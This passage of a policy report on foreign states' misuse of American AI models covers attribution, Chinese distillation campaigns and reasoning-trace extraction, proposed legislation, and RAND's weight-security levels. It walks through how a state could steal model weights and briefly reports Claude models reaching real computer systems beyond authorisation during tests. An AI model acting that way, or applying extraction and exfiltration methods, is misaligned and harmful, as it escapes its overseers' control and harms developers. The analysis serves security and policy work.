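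The filters also let through some work that Anthropic considers potentially dangerous. A customer of a different reseller had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application, in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Anthropic's filters did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

No case in Anthropic's September report or OpenAI's two 2026 reports on China-linked users shows a state using an American model to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The reports describe no nuclear or radiological cases. The closest to a chemical case is a pair of projects on toxins and venoms, both with mainly medical aims.

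A stated medical or defensive purpose is only mildly reassuring, because a serious weapons programme would claim one too, and its own scientists might believe it. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had harmful uses. A government would need intelligence about the laboratories to work out what those efforts were for.

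### How providers decide who is responsible

Providers use three main kinds of evidence for attribution. The first is information from the account, including the email address, the telephone number and whatever users reveal about themselves. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account whose registration email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Anthropic banned three Iranian propagandists who had hidden their location but repeatedly named their employers in conversations with Claude.

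Network evidence covers the internet addresses and servers through which requests arrive. Because most users in blocked countries disguise their location, this evidence is often better for linking accounts to each other than for identifying their country. Anthropic found, for instance, that two Chinese surveillance operations used the same commercial exit point for their traffic.

Behavioural evidence includes language, working hours and choice of targets. OpenAI banned a few accounts whose users wrote to American officials and policy analysts on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consulting firm. The users wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese characters, which are standard on the mainland but not in Hong Kong, and mostly worked mainland office hours. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably came from China. It didn't claim that they belonged to an intelligence service, although the emails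 resembled a spy agency's recruitment approach.

Investigators combine these clues and may rate their confidence in a particular claim as low, medium or high. A summary can easily obscure which claim they rated.

| Case | What the provider concluded | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria (Anthropic) | The user was a contractor for Chinese state security, not a state body acting directly | Low |
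| Daily briefings on Chinese dissidents (Anthropic) | A contractor produced them for government clients | Medium |
| Surveillance tools in Iran (Anthropic) | The units were associated with paramilitary domestic security bodies | High |
| Fraudulent job applications (OpenAI) | The behaviour was consistent with North Korean schemes | None given |

In the Syrian case, Anthropic had little doubt that the operation served the Chinese government. It had low confidence only about whether the user was a contractor or an official. An annual assessment that listed the case simply as "China, low confidence" would mislead Congress into thinking the link to the Chinese government was in doubt.

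AI is also making some of the old clues to an attacker's identity less useful. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an attack, but Anthropic no longer considers that reliable because models give amateurs similar abilities. Requests made with a stolen account key also look like they come from its rightful owner.

A group in Changsha, China, shows how ambiguous attribution can be. Its members targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign governments, and collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Two members were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is the most puzzling detail for a supposed foreign espionage operation. Anthropic called the campaign espionage but named no state sponsor.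 A government could go further by adding intercepted messages and victims' records, and it would want that evidence before joining its allies in a public accusation.

### Missing users and unknown outcomes

Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed. A higher total next year could mean more hackers or better detection.

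The users who get caught are probably also more careless than the rest. Someone who tells a chatbot which ministry employs them is easier to find than someone who asks routine questions through a stolen business account. The most skilled state users, who should worry a government most, are therefore probably the most under-represented among those caught.

Each company also sees only part of an operation. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* found that attackers increasingly use several models for different parts of their work. The newest evidence is mostly about models below the frontier. Except for one case of illicit copying, all the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos. That may be because the stronger models have tighter safeguards and, for Mythos, few authorised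 users. The report therefore doesn't show what a state could do with one of the stronger models.

It is even harder to show that a model changed the outcome. Anthropic tries to estimate uplift by comparing the harm people did with AI to the harm they would have done without any AI. That method can overstate what Claude adds for a user who could switch to a free Chinese model.

In a rare case, OpenAI could see what happened after ChatGPT refused a request. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. About two weeks after the refusal, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. Other reports from this user mentioned locally run Chinese models, including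 DeepSeek and Qwen.

The campaign seems to have failed anyway. OpenAI found videos with no more than four views each and posts that hardly anyone had shared. The refusal didn't stop the operation, and there is little sign that ChatGPT's help would have made it succeed. OpenAI found out about the campaign only because the user came back and asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report. If the user had taken the report to another model, OpenAI could easily have believed that its refusal had prevented the campaign.

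## Chinese companies accused of copying American models

The user who reported on the Takaichi campaign also mentioned running DeepSeek and Qwen locally. American officials accuse the makers of those models, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of building them partly by distillation, which means training on the answers of American models. A company can do this without ever asking for anything harmful, for example by sending Claude thousands of ordinary programming problems. Any danger comes later, from what the company's own model has learned.

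### How one model learns from another

A copier starts by choosing prompts. Every answer costs money and risks exposing the account, so it makes sense to choose subjects where the American model is strong and the copier's own is weak. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Sending tens of thousands of variations on that prompt from hundreds of accounts produces a training set.

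After collecting the answers, the copier uses software to filter out duplicates and errors. If the answers are computer code, the copier can run each one and keep those that work. The copier then trains the student model on the remaining answers, usually by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to give the saved answer to each prompt.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a copier can also use the American model to grade the work of the model it is training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained attempts hard problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. A simple program can grade arithmetic, but only a very capable model can judge whether a large piece of software still works correctly after being translated into another programming language. The copier's model then learns from its own graded attempts instead of from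 the American model's answers.

The most useful material for copying a model is its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that comes before an answer. American developers often hide it and show customers a summary. In November 2026, OpenAI published an experiment in which it trained student models from the same base model on either a stronger model's exact reasoning or the summaries and final answers that customers see. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the student models trained on the exact reasoning did better on cybersecurity tests, including after light reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to hide reasoning. But the experiment compared two kinds of copied data, so it doesn't show how much either would help a Chinese developer.

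It is less clear which skills transfer best. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Programming may be easier to copy, or Chinese developers may have focused on skills that customers pay for. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, points out that the student model also needs enough data and computing power to learn.

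Safeguards do not reliably transfer to the copy, according to Just Security. A company copying a model has little reason to collect its refusals, so the copy can acquire much of a skill, such as finding software flaws, without the limits the American developer put on its use.

### Anthropic's evidence

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table also gives each campaign's rough size in tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That range comes from CNAS estimates made with a method used by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI.

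| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Rough size in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive answers to suit censors | 1.5–3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, using and coordinating tools | 130–325 billion |

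DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, a way to obtain something like its hidden chain of thought. Moonshot spread its requests over hundreds of accounts of different types and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

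Anthropic attributed each campaign with high confidence. It used request metadata to trace one campaign to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata from another to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The activity it attributed to MiniMax was consistent with that company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. This evidence is stronger than language and working hours alone, but Anthropic published none of the underlying records. It also competes with all three companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for the chip export controls it has long supported.

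DeepSeek's campaign was surprisingly small. Its share of the copied data was probably smaller than the dataset used to fine-tune its R1 model, about 6.4 billion tokens, while MiniMax's share was 20 to 50 times as large as that dataset. CNAS argues that dividing the copied data among the three companies would give each one orders of magnitude more than the R1 dataset, but this assumes equal shares. Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude's answers could have mattered a great deal to MiniMax. The case that copying mattered to DeepSeek depends more on what it took from other providers or without being caught.

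### Later accusations

OpenAI had made its own accusation on 12 February, in a memo to the House select committee on China. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that, according to OpenAI, accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that disguised their source, and employees had written code to collect answers automatically. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026), the memo also pointed to other Chinese developers and to university laboratories. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, but did not name the culprit.

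On 22 July, the White House's Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had trained its K3 model on Anthropic's Fable and had used advanced American servers in Thailand to get around export controls. Park (2026), in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, reported the accusation four days before Moonshot was due to release K3's weights.

That same month, OpenAI faced a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, not by breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no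 hard evidence.

The broadest claim is in a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September, which describes distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of its details are hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, yet R1 came out in early 2025, months before either American model. They may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but an official assessment should check the lists before repeating them.

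### China's answer and the dispute over effects

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the February memo, and Moonshot had not responded to the White House when Park wrote.

The Chinese government has responded more forcefully. Its embassy called the White House's April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. On 9 September, the day after the advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in America, and accused Washington of a double standard. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) also reports that the ministry threatened to retaliate if the United States acts against Chinese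 AI companies on these grounds.

The ministry is right about distillation itself. American companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and OpenAI offers customers tools for doing so. Writers, artists and news organisations are also suing American developers for allegedly training on their work without permission. But the American complaint concerns fake accounts, disguised locations and broken contracts, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address.

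Researchers also disagree about how much distillation has helped. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told the German broadcaster DW that Moonshot's success with Kimi owed much to talent, infrastructure and resources. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. His organisation represents developers who say Chinese companies copied them, and "helped" leaves unclear how much of the change was due to distillation.

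Nobody has directly measured how much the copied data improves Chinese models. An analyst would have to train the same model twice, with and without that data, which CNAS estimates would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even if the developer handed over its model and data. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not put this much effort into copying if it didn't help them. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on "shortcuts", and notes that relatively few firms in China sell expert training data.

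This is a good argument that distillation is useful to Chinese developers, but it doesn't show that distillation is the core of their strategy, since a company with excellent engineers and plenty of chips would also copy answers if that saved it three months of work. The evidence supports the claim that large-scale copying took place and probably saved time and money, but it is not enough to estimate how many months were saved.

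### Keeping copiers out

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Since September 2025, it has also barred Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate, so a Shanghai developer can't get an account by opening an office in Singapore. Because the rule depends on who owns a company rather than what it does, it cuts off companies with no interest in training AI, such as a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore. A company determined to copy Claude can still buy access from a reseller that hides who the customer is.

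Identity checks are meant to catch the second kind of customer. Anthropic has tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers most often abused the accounts offered to those groups. Honest applicants must now spend more time proving who they are and hand over more personal information. Large proxy networks can keep operating when they lose an account. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with other customers' requests.

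Providers also monitor usage for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of similar prompts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI bans entire networks at once, thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts in a week. An honest customer who bought access through a reseller in one of these networks could lose it too. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. That promise protects a law firm's confidential documents, but it also prevents Anthropic from seeing when someone is copying its model.

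Hiding the reasoning can work well even when the provider doesn't know who is asking. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. But O'Shei objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent has stopped following instructions. The agencies' suggestion of subtly altering answers for suspected copiers seems worse for honest users, because a wrongly suspected customer would pay for poorer answers without knowing it.

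Sharing signs of copying between companies would help most when a copier spreads its requests over several providers. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Companies hesitate to go further, partly because American antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, would protect cooperation against specified security risks, including distillation. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together, and price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal. The risk for ordinary users is that a provider that wrongly suspects them will pass that suspicion on to others.

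### H.R. 8283 and the October bill

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. As introduced, it would give the Secretary of State 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and who had run the fraudulent account networks. The assessment would also have to cover:

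- whether agencies of China, Russia or another designated country had given material help
- the methods used and, where possible, the number of attempts over two years
- the economic and security consequences of successful attacks
- a diplomatic strategy for working with allies to detect and prevent them

The assessment in H.R. 8283 is much closer to a risk assessment than what H.R. 7058 requires, because officials would have to estimate the consequences of the copying and look for government involvement in it. The bill names only China and Russia as countries of concern, though the Secretary of State could add certain others. But any foreign person who attacks an American model counts as an "entity of concern", so the assessment could still cover copying by Iranians.

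The bill's broad definition of an attack covers unauthorised querying to train another model if the querying bypasses access controls, uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid such training. The definition would therefore cover a company that used a valid account in its own name but broke those terms. It might not cover a company that bought other people's conversations with the model, because that company would not have queried the model.

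Under the bill, the State Department would publish a list of attackers, and the President could freeze their American assets but would not have to. Officials would have 210 days from enactment to decide whether to add companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, with the first assessment due 30 days before that deadline. Read literally, this requirement covers only companies identified after that assessment is complete, so the compulsory review could leave out the campaigns that prompted the bill.

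Critics want other changes. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) asks Congress to explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and security testing. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for amendments covering information-sharing and federal agencies' access to models from the companies concerned.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Representatives Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed in October, is less strict. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to distinguish such attacks from the ordinary sharing of open models. Harrigan told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that adversaries could stay 6 to 12 months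 behind for 5–10% of American spending, then overtake if the American market falters. This is a theory about Chinese strategy, and his cost figure would be hard to check for the same reasons that nobody has measured distillation's effect. The guidance would still be useful because smaller American developers may lack a team to investigate proxy networks.

### Messages to Beijing and to allies

In a memo to the heads of federal agencies on 23 April (NSTM-4), the White House publicly accused actors based in China of copying American models, three weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing. It promised steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold foreign copiers accountable. In July, the administration tried to limit the dispute. Kratsios said that legitimate distillation plays a "vital role" in open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes this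 as a possible basis for acting against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general.

That distinction should also make it easier to persuade other governments. A country whose companies rely on free Chinese models might refuse to join a campaign against open models but agree to shut down fraudulent resellers. The September advisory calls for sharing information with allies, and the alleged use of servers in Thailand shows why Washington may need their help. H.R. 8283 would require officials to locate the proxy networks' offices and data centres where possible, so American diplomats could ask governments to investigate specific sites.

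Beijing is harder to persuade. Its Commerce Ministry denies the accusations, so the government is unlikely to promise to stop the copying. American agencies also claim only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, which gives diplomats little basis for pressing Beijing.

### Why distillation needs its own count

Closing an account stops a hacker from misusing a hosted model through it, but does less against a company that is copying the model. The company can't collect more answers through that account, but it keeps the student model it has trained and can reuse the saved answers to train its next one. Other Chinese developers can then distil the student model. CNAS cites a Chinese army unit, responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan, that worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek. If copied answers improved that system, an American provider couldn't cut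 off the army's use of it by closing an account.

An assessor who counted only harmful requests would miss almost all of this copying, because a copier's prompts may be as harmless as programming exercises. Counting exchanges isn't enough either, because a hundred thousand that expose a model's reasoning could be more useful to a copier than a million routine ones.

The student model's ability is a better measure. Government testers could compare a new Chinese model with the company's previous one, then estimate how much later the company would have reached the same level without American models' answers. Small controlled experiments, which CNAS recommends, would help, but the estimate would still need a wide range. Officials would also have to revise it with each generation, because the advantage shrinks as American models improve and the copied answers become dated.

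Anyone measuring the harm from distillation would also need to avoid counting the same harm twice. If a criminal uses a distilled model to rob a bank, the robbery itself counts as misuse. The harm attributed to distillation should include only the extra damage that copying made possible, or the number of months sooner that the robbery happened because of it.

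## Theft of model weights and RAND's security levels

A thief who copies Claude's weights gets the whole model, rather than the limited set of abilities a company can get by distilling it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could remove the safeguards and redistribute the altered model at scale.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents that year in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. Someone who stole a model's weights could remove the same safeguards and choose the targets.

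A developer can't undo the theft of model weights, because the thief keeps the copied files. Publishing weights is just as irreversible, but a developer can test a model before publishing it and hold it back if it seems too dangerous. A thief can take a model that its developer has held back, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The lag between released models can therefore understate how much a state would gain from a theft.

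### What the thief still needs

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, lists two things a thief needs besides the weights: the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture is the structure into which the weights fit, and the thief might steal it separately or work it out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5,000 for a billion tokens, while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Newer models have different costs, but running one is still far cheaper than training it.

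The thief also needs engineers and enough suitable chips, since a frontier model can take up terabytes and has to be spread over many chips. China has both. North Korea could probably run a stolen model for one hacking unit much more easily than for its whole government.

A stolen model becomes outdated, and the thief may not know how to build the next one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to RAND's report, compares stolen weights with stolen know-how, such as a better training method. Know-how can improve several generations of models, so some of it may be worth more than any single model. But it is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and staff to train models. China could benefit from either kind of theft, while Iran would probably gain more from the weights. Theft of weights is the most serious form of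 access because the thief can use the model's full abilities almost at once.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels of security

RAND's report is the origin of the scale that most people now use to discuss this danger. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They identified 38 methods of attack and grouped them into nine families:

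- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- AI-specific attacks, including distillation
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND then defined five classes of attacker, based on the people, time and money behind a single operation, and a matching security level for each. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

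| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic access controls, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive activity, outside security reviews |
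| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Software that makes copying weights difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
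| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND defines level 5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" stop the matching attacker, while at level 5 someone could "plausibly" claim that the system stops most of the matching attacker's operations. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5. RAND presents the measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a compliance standard, so a company that adopts every level 3 measure has not proved that it can stop a crime syndicate.

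### A level 3 developer against a leading state

Suppose a developer has adopted every level 3 measure. Its newest model takes up 2 terabytes on a few dedicated servers. Employees can use the model only through software that makes copying the weights difficult, and a security team watches for unusual behaviour. A leading state then begins a standard operation with 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. That is ten times the staff and budget that level 3 should withstand, and the state can also use its existing hacking tools and its ability to intercept communications.

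The specialists might start with an engineer's home computer. The breach of the password company LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw in a media program that could have been patched more than two years earlier. With the engineer's login details, the specialists could enter the developer's network, then use a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, to get past the program guarding the weights. If that failed, they could bribe the engineer or tamper with equipment from a supplier.

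Attackers would still have to get the weights out. At 10 megabytes per second, copying 2 terabytes takes a little over two days. At level 4, the developer would limit outgoing data in hardware, so a software flaw couldn't remove the limit. With a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, copying would take about 230 days. Answers are tiny compared with weights, so the same limit would still allow about 25,000 tokens of text per second, at four characters per token. A busy service would need a higher limit, which would shorten the copying time. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

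RAND doesn't estimate the overall chance that such an operation would succeed. If each attempt had a one-in-five chance (an invented figure), five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one success. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, so they could try again after a failure.

The developer could therefore expect to stop most criminals and make a state work harder, but shouldn't count on keeping the weights from a state that keeps trying. The developer might not notice the theft, since most advanced hacking campaigns go undiscovered for years. A few of RAND's experts, however, thought level 3 was enough against any attacker.

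### What the companies say and what outsiders think

Outside estimates put most leading developers near level 3. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) judged that most were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on level 4. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit working on level 5, and called this her own estimate. The *Financial Times*'s report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences would stop criminals but not skilled government hackers also fits level 3. Neither source gives outsiders a way to check the rating.

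Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining its "ASL-3" protections, which are Anthropic's own standard and not the same as RAND's level 3. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate AI research, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. Anthropic will not commit to following that recommendation on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would determine the pace of AI development.

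The policy has no similar threshold for hacking ability. A commentary by a security specialist, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds this odd, because hacking ability led to more of the changes in that month's report, including changes to the appendix on weight security, than anything else. A state's hackers would also have an obvious reason to steal this ability.

Anthropic promises some security work regardless of what its competitors do. By April 2026, it had launched "moonshot" research projects, which look for unconventional ways to resist the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by employees or models.

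In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described further voluntary steps the company had taken. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on security. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

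A delay costs money, so it is better evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously than a policy document is. It also means Anthropic considered its existing security inadequate for the next model. The passage doesn't give a RAND security level for either the old standard or the new one.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that many people have access to a model's weights because many teams help train it. A dedicated team monitors who has access and how they use it, and looks for ways to reduce access. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, contributed to the SL5 Task Force's draft standard for level 5. Stuckey's involvement shows that OpenAI is interested in stronger security, but not how secure its weights are now.

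According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have promised to secure their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

### Known cases and the risk from insiders

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing news reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither news report was about a state breaking into a developer's network.

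The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States have also broken into similar organisations. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists recent Chinese operations against Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies.

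The best-known insider case, which Thiergart cites, involved a Chinese engineer at Google who took more than 500 chip-design documents rather than model weights. Many specialists regard Google as a leader in security, so the case suggests that strong defences against outside hackers don't necessarily stop an employee who already has access.

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can make the choice easier by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions also helps, since an attacker would then have to recruit or deceive both.

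Screening employees is harder. Thiergart says that a very high proportion of technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens, and that government security clearances take too long for the industry. Excluding foreign staff would remove some potential spies, but also many of the people who build the models, and it would not stop an American who needs money from selling the weights. Monitoring what each person does with the weights is better targeted, though a patient insider may know what the monitors look for.

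### The dispute over level 5

RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of how developers could reach it. The goal is that by 2028 or 2029, a company could activate level 5 within six months of deciding to. Companies would have to start preparing years earlier because secure buildings and chips take so long to develop.

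The draft would put training and internal use of the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The computers on that network that use the weights directly would be in "weight enclaves", with each enclave in a single building. Physical limits on outgoing data would stop a thief from sending out the weights even if other defences failed.

Thiergart and colleagues want level 5 mainly for companies that are close to fully automating AI research, while Anthropic recommends only about level 4 for models with that ability. Level 4 should stop a state's standard operations, but a state might well make stealing such a model one of its top priorities, so the case for level 5 seems stronger. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, and that its members would not need to guard their weights against each other. Leaving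 weights unguarded in this way would require a great deal of trust in a rival's promises.

The main objection to level 5 is that it would slow research. Thiergart herself said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would have prohibitive costs for AI companies. Under the draft, large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. It is also unclear how a company could serve customers from such a system. It could keep its newest model isolated for research and sell access to weaker ones, but it would give up revenue from its best product.

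Amodei's six-week delay allows a rough comparison of these costs with the benefits. He wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the delay uses up about 12–23% of that lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the delay would need to reduce the chance of theft by at least 12–23 percentage points to be worthwhile. Counting the harm that criminals or other states could do with the stolen model strengthens the case for delay. But if another American developer has a similar model and weaker security, China could steal that one instead, and Anthropic's delay would achieve much less.

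Technical problems also remain. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor for some of the protections that level 5 would build into the AI chip itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects securing hardware supply chains and facilities to take years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and development.

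Companies would probably need the government's help to reach level 5. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private employer can vet its staff well enough without classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Thiergart has also suggested that the government offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a high level. RAND has separately studied how regulators enforce security in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, where compliance depends partly on inspections and penalties. Common requirements would help stop thieves from turning to less secure companies, a problem no single company can solve. Export licensing rules for weights would not help with this, because thieves would ignore them.

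The critics' objections are strongest against applying level 5 security to every model, and much weaker against preparing it for the few models a state would most want to steal. Preparation is expensive, but a developer that waits until its model can automate research may have to choose between years of delay and inadequate security.

### What an assessor would need to know

A government assessor would need to know several things about each major developer:

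- which models a foreign state would most want, including unreleased ones
- how many copies of the weights exist, where they are and who can reach them
- how the defences performed when outsiders tried to steal the weights
- which real attacks the developer has detected and how far the attackers got

The assessor would also need intelligence on whether a state has already stolen weights and whether it has the chips and engineers to use them.

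Public sources can't answer most of these questions, partly because a detailed description of a company's defences would help attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on weight security, but the company's policy allows it to redact sensitive details from such reports. A developer also can't disclose a theft it hasn't noticed, and a state that has stolen a model has strong reasons to hide the theft.

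Officials could learn more by having cleared specialists try to steal the weights, with the developer's permission, and report the results confidentially. They would need to state how many people took part, for how long and with what budget. If five testers fail after a month, the developer may be safe from a small criminal group, but the test would be weak evidence that it could stop 100 state hackers working for a year.

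## Models anyone can download, and what denying access is worth

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, so any army with enough suitable chips can run the model on its own network. An adversary that loses access to Claude or GPT can switch to a model like Kimi. The value of denying access therefore depends on the quality of the models that anyone can download.

### From Llama to Chinese models

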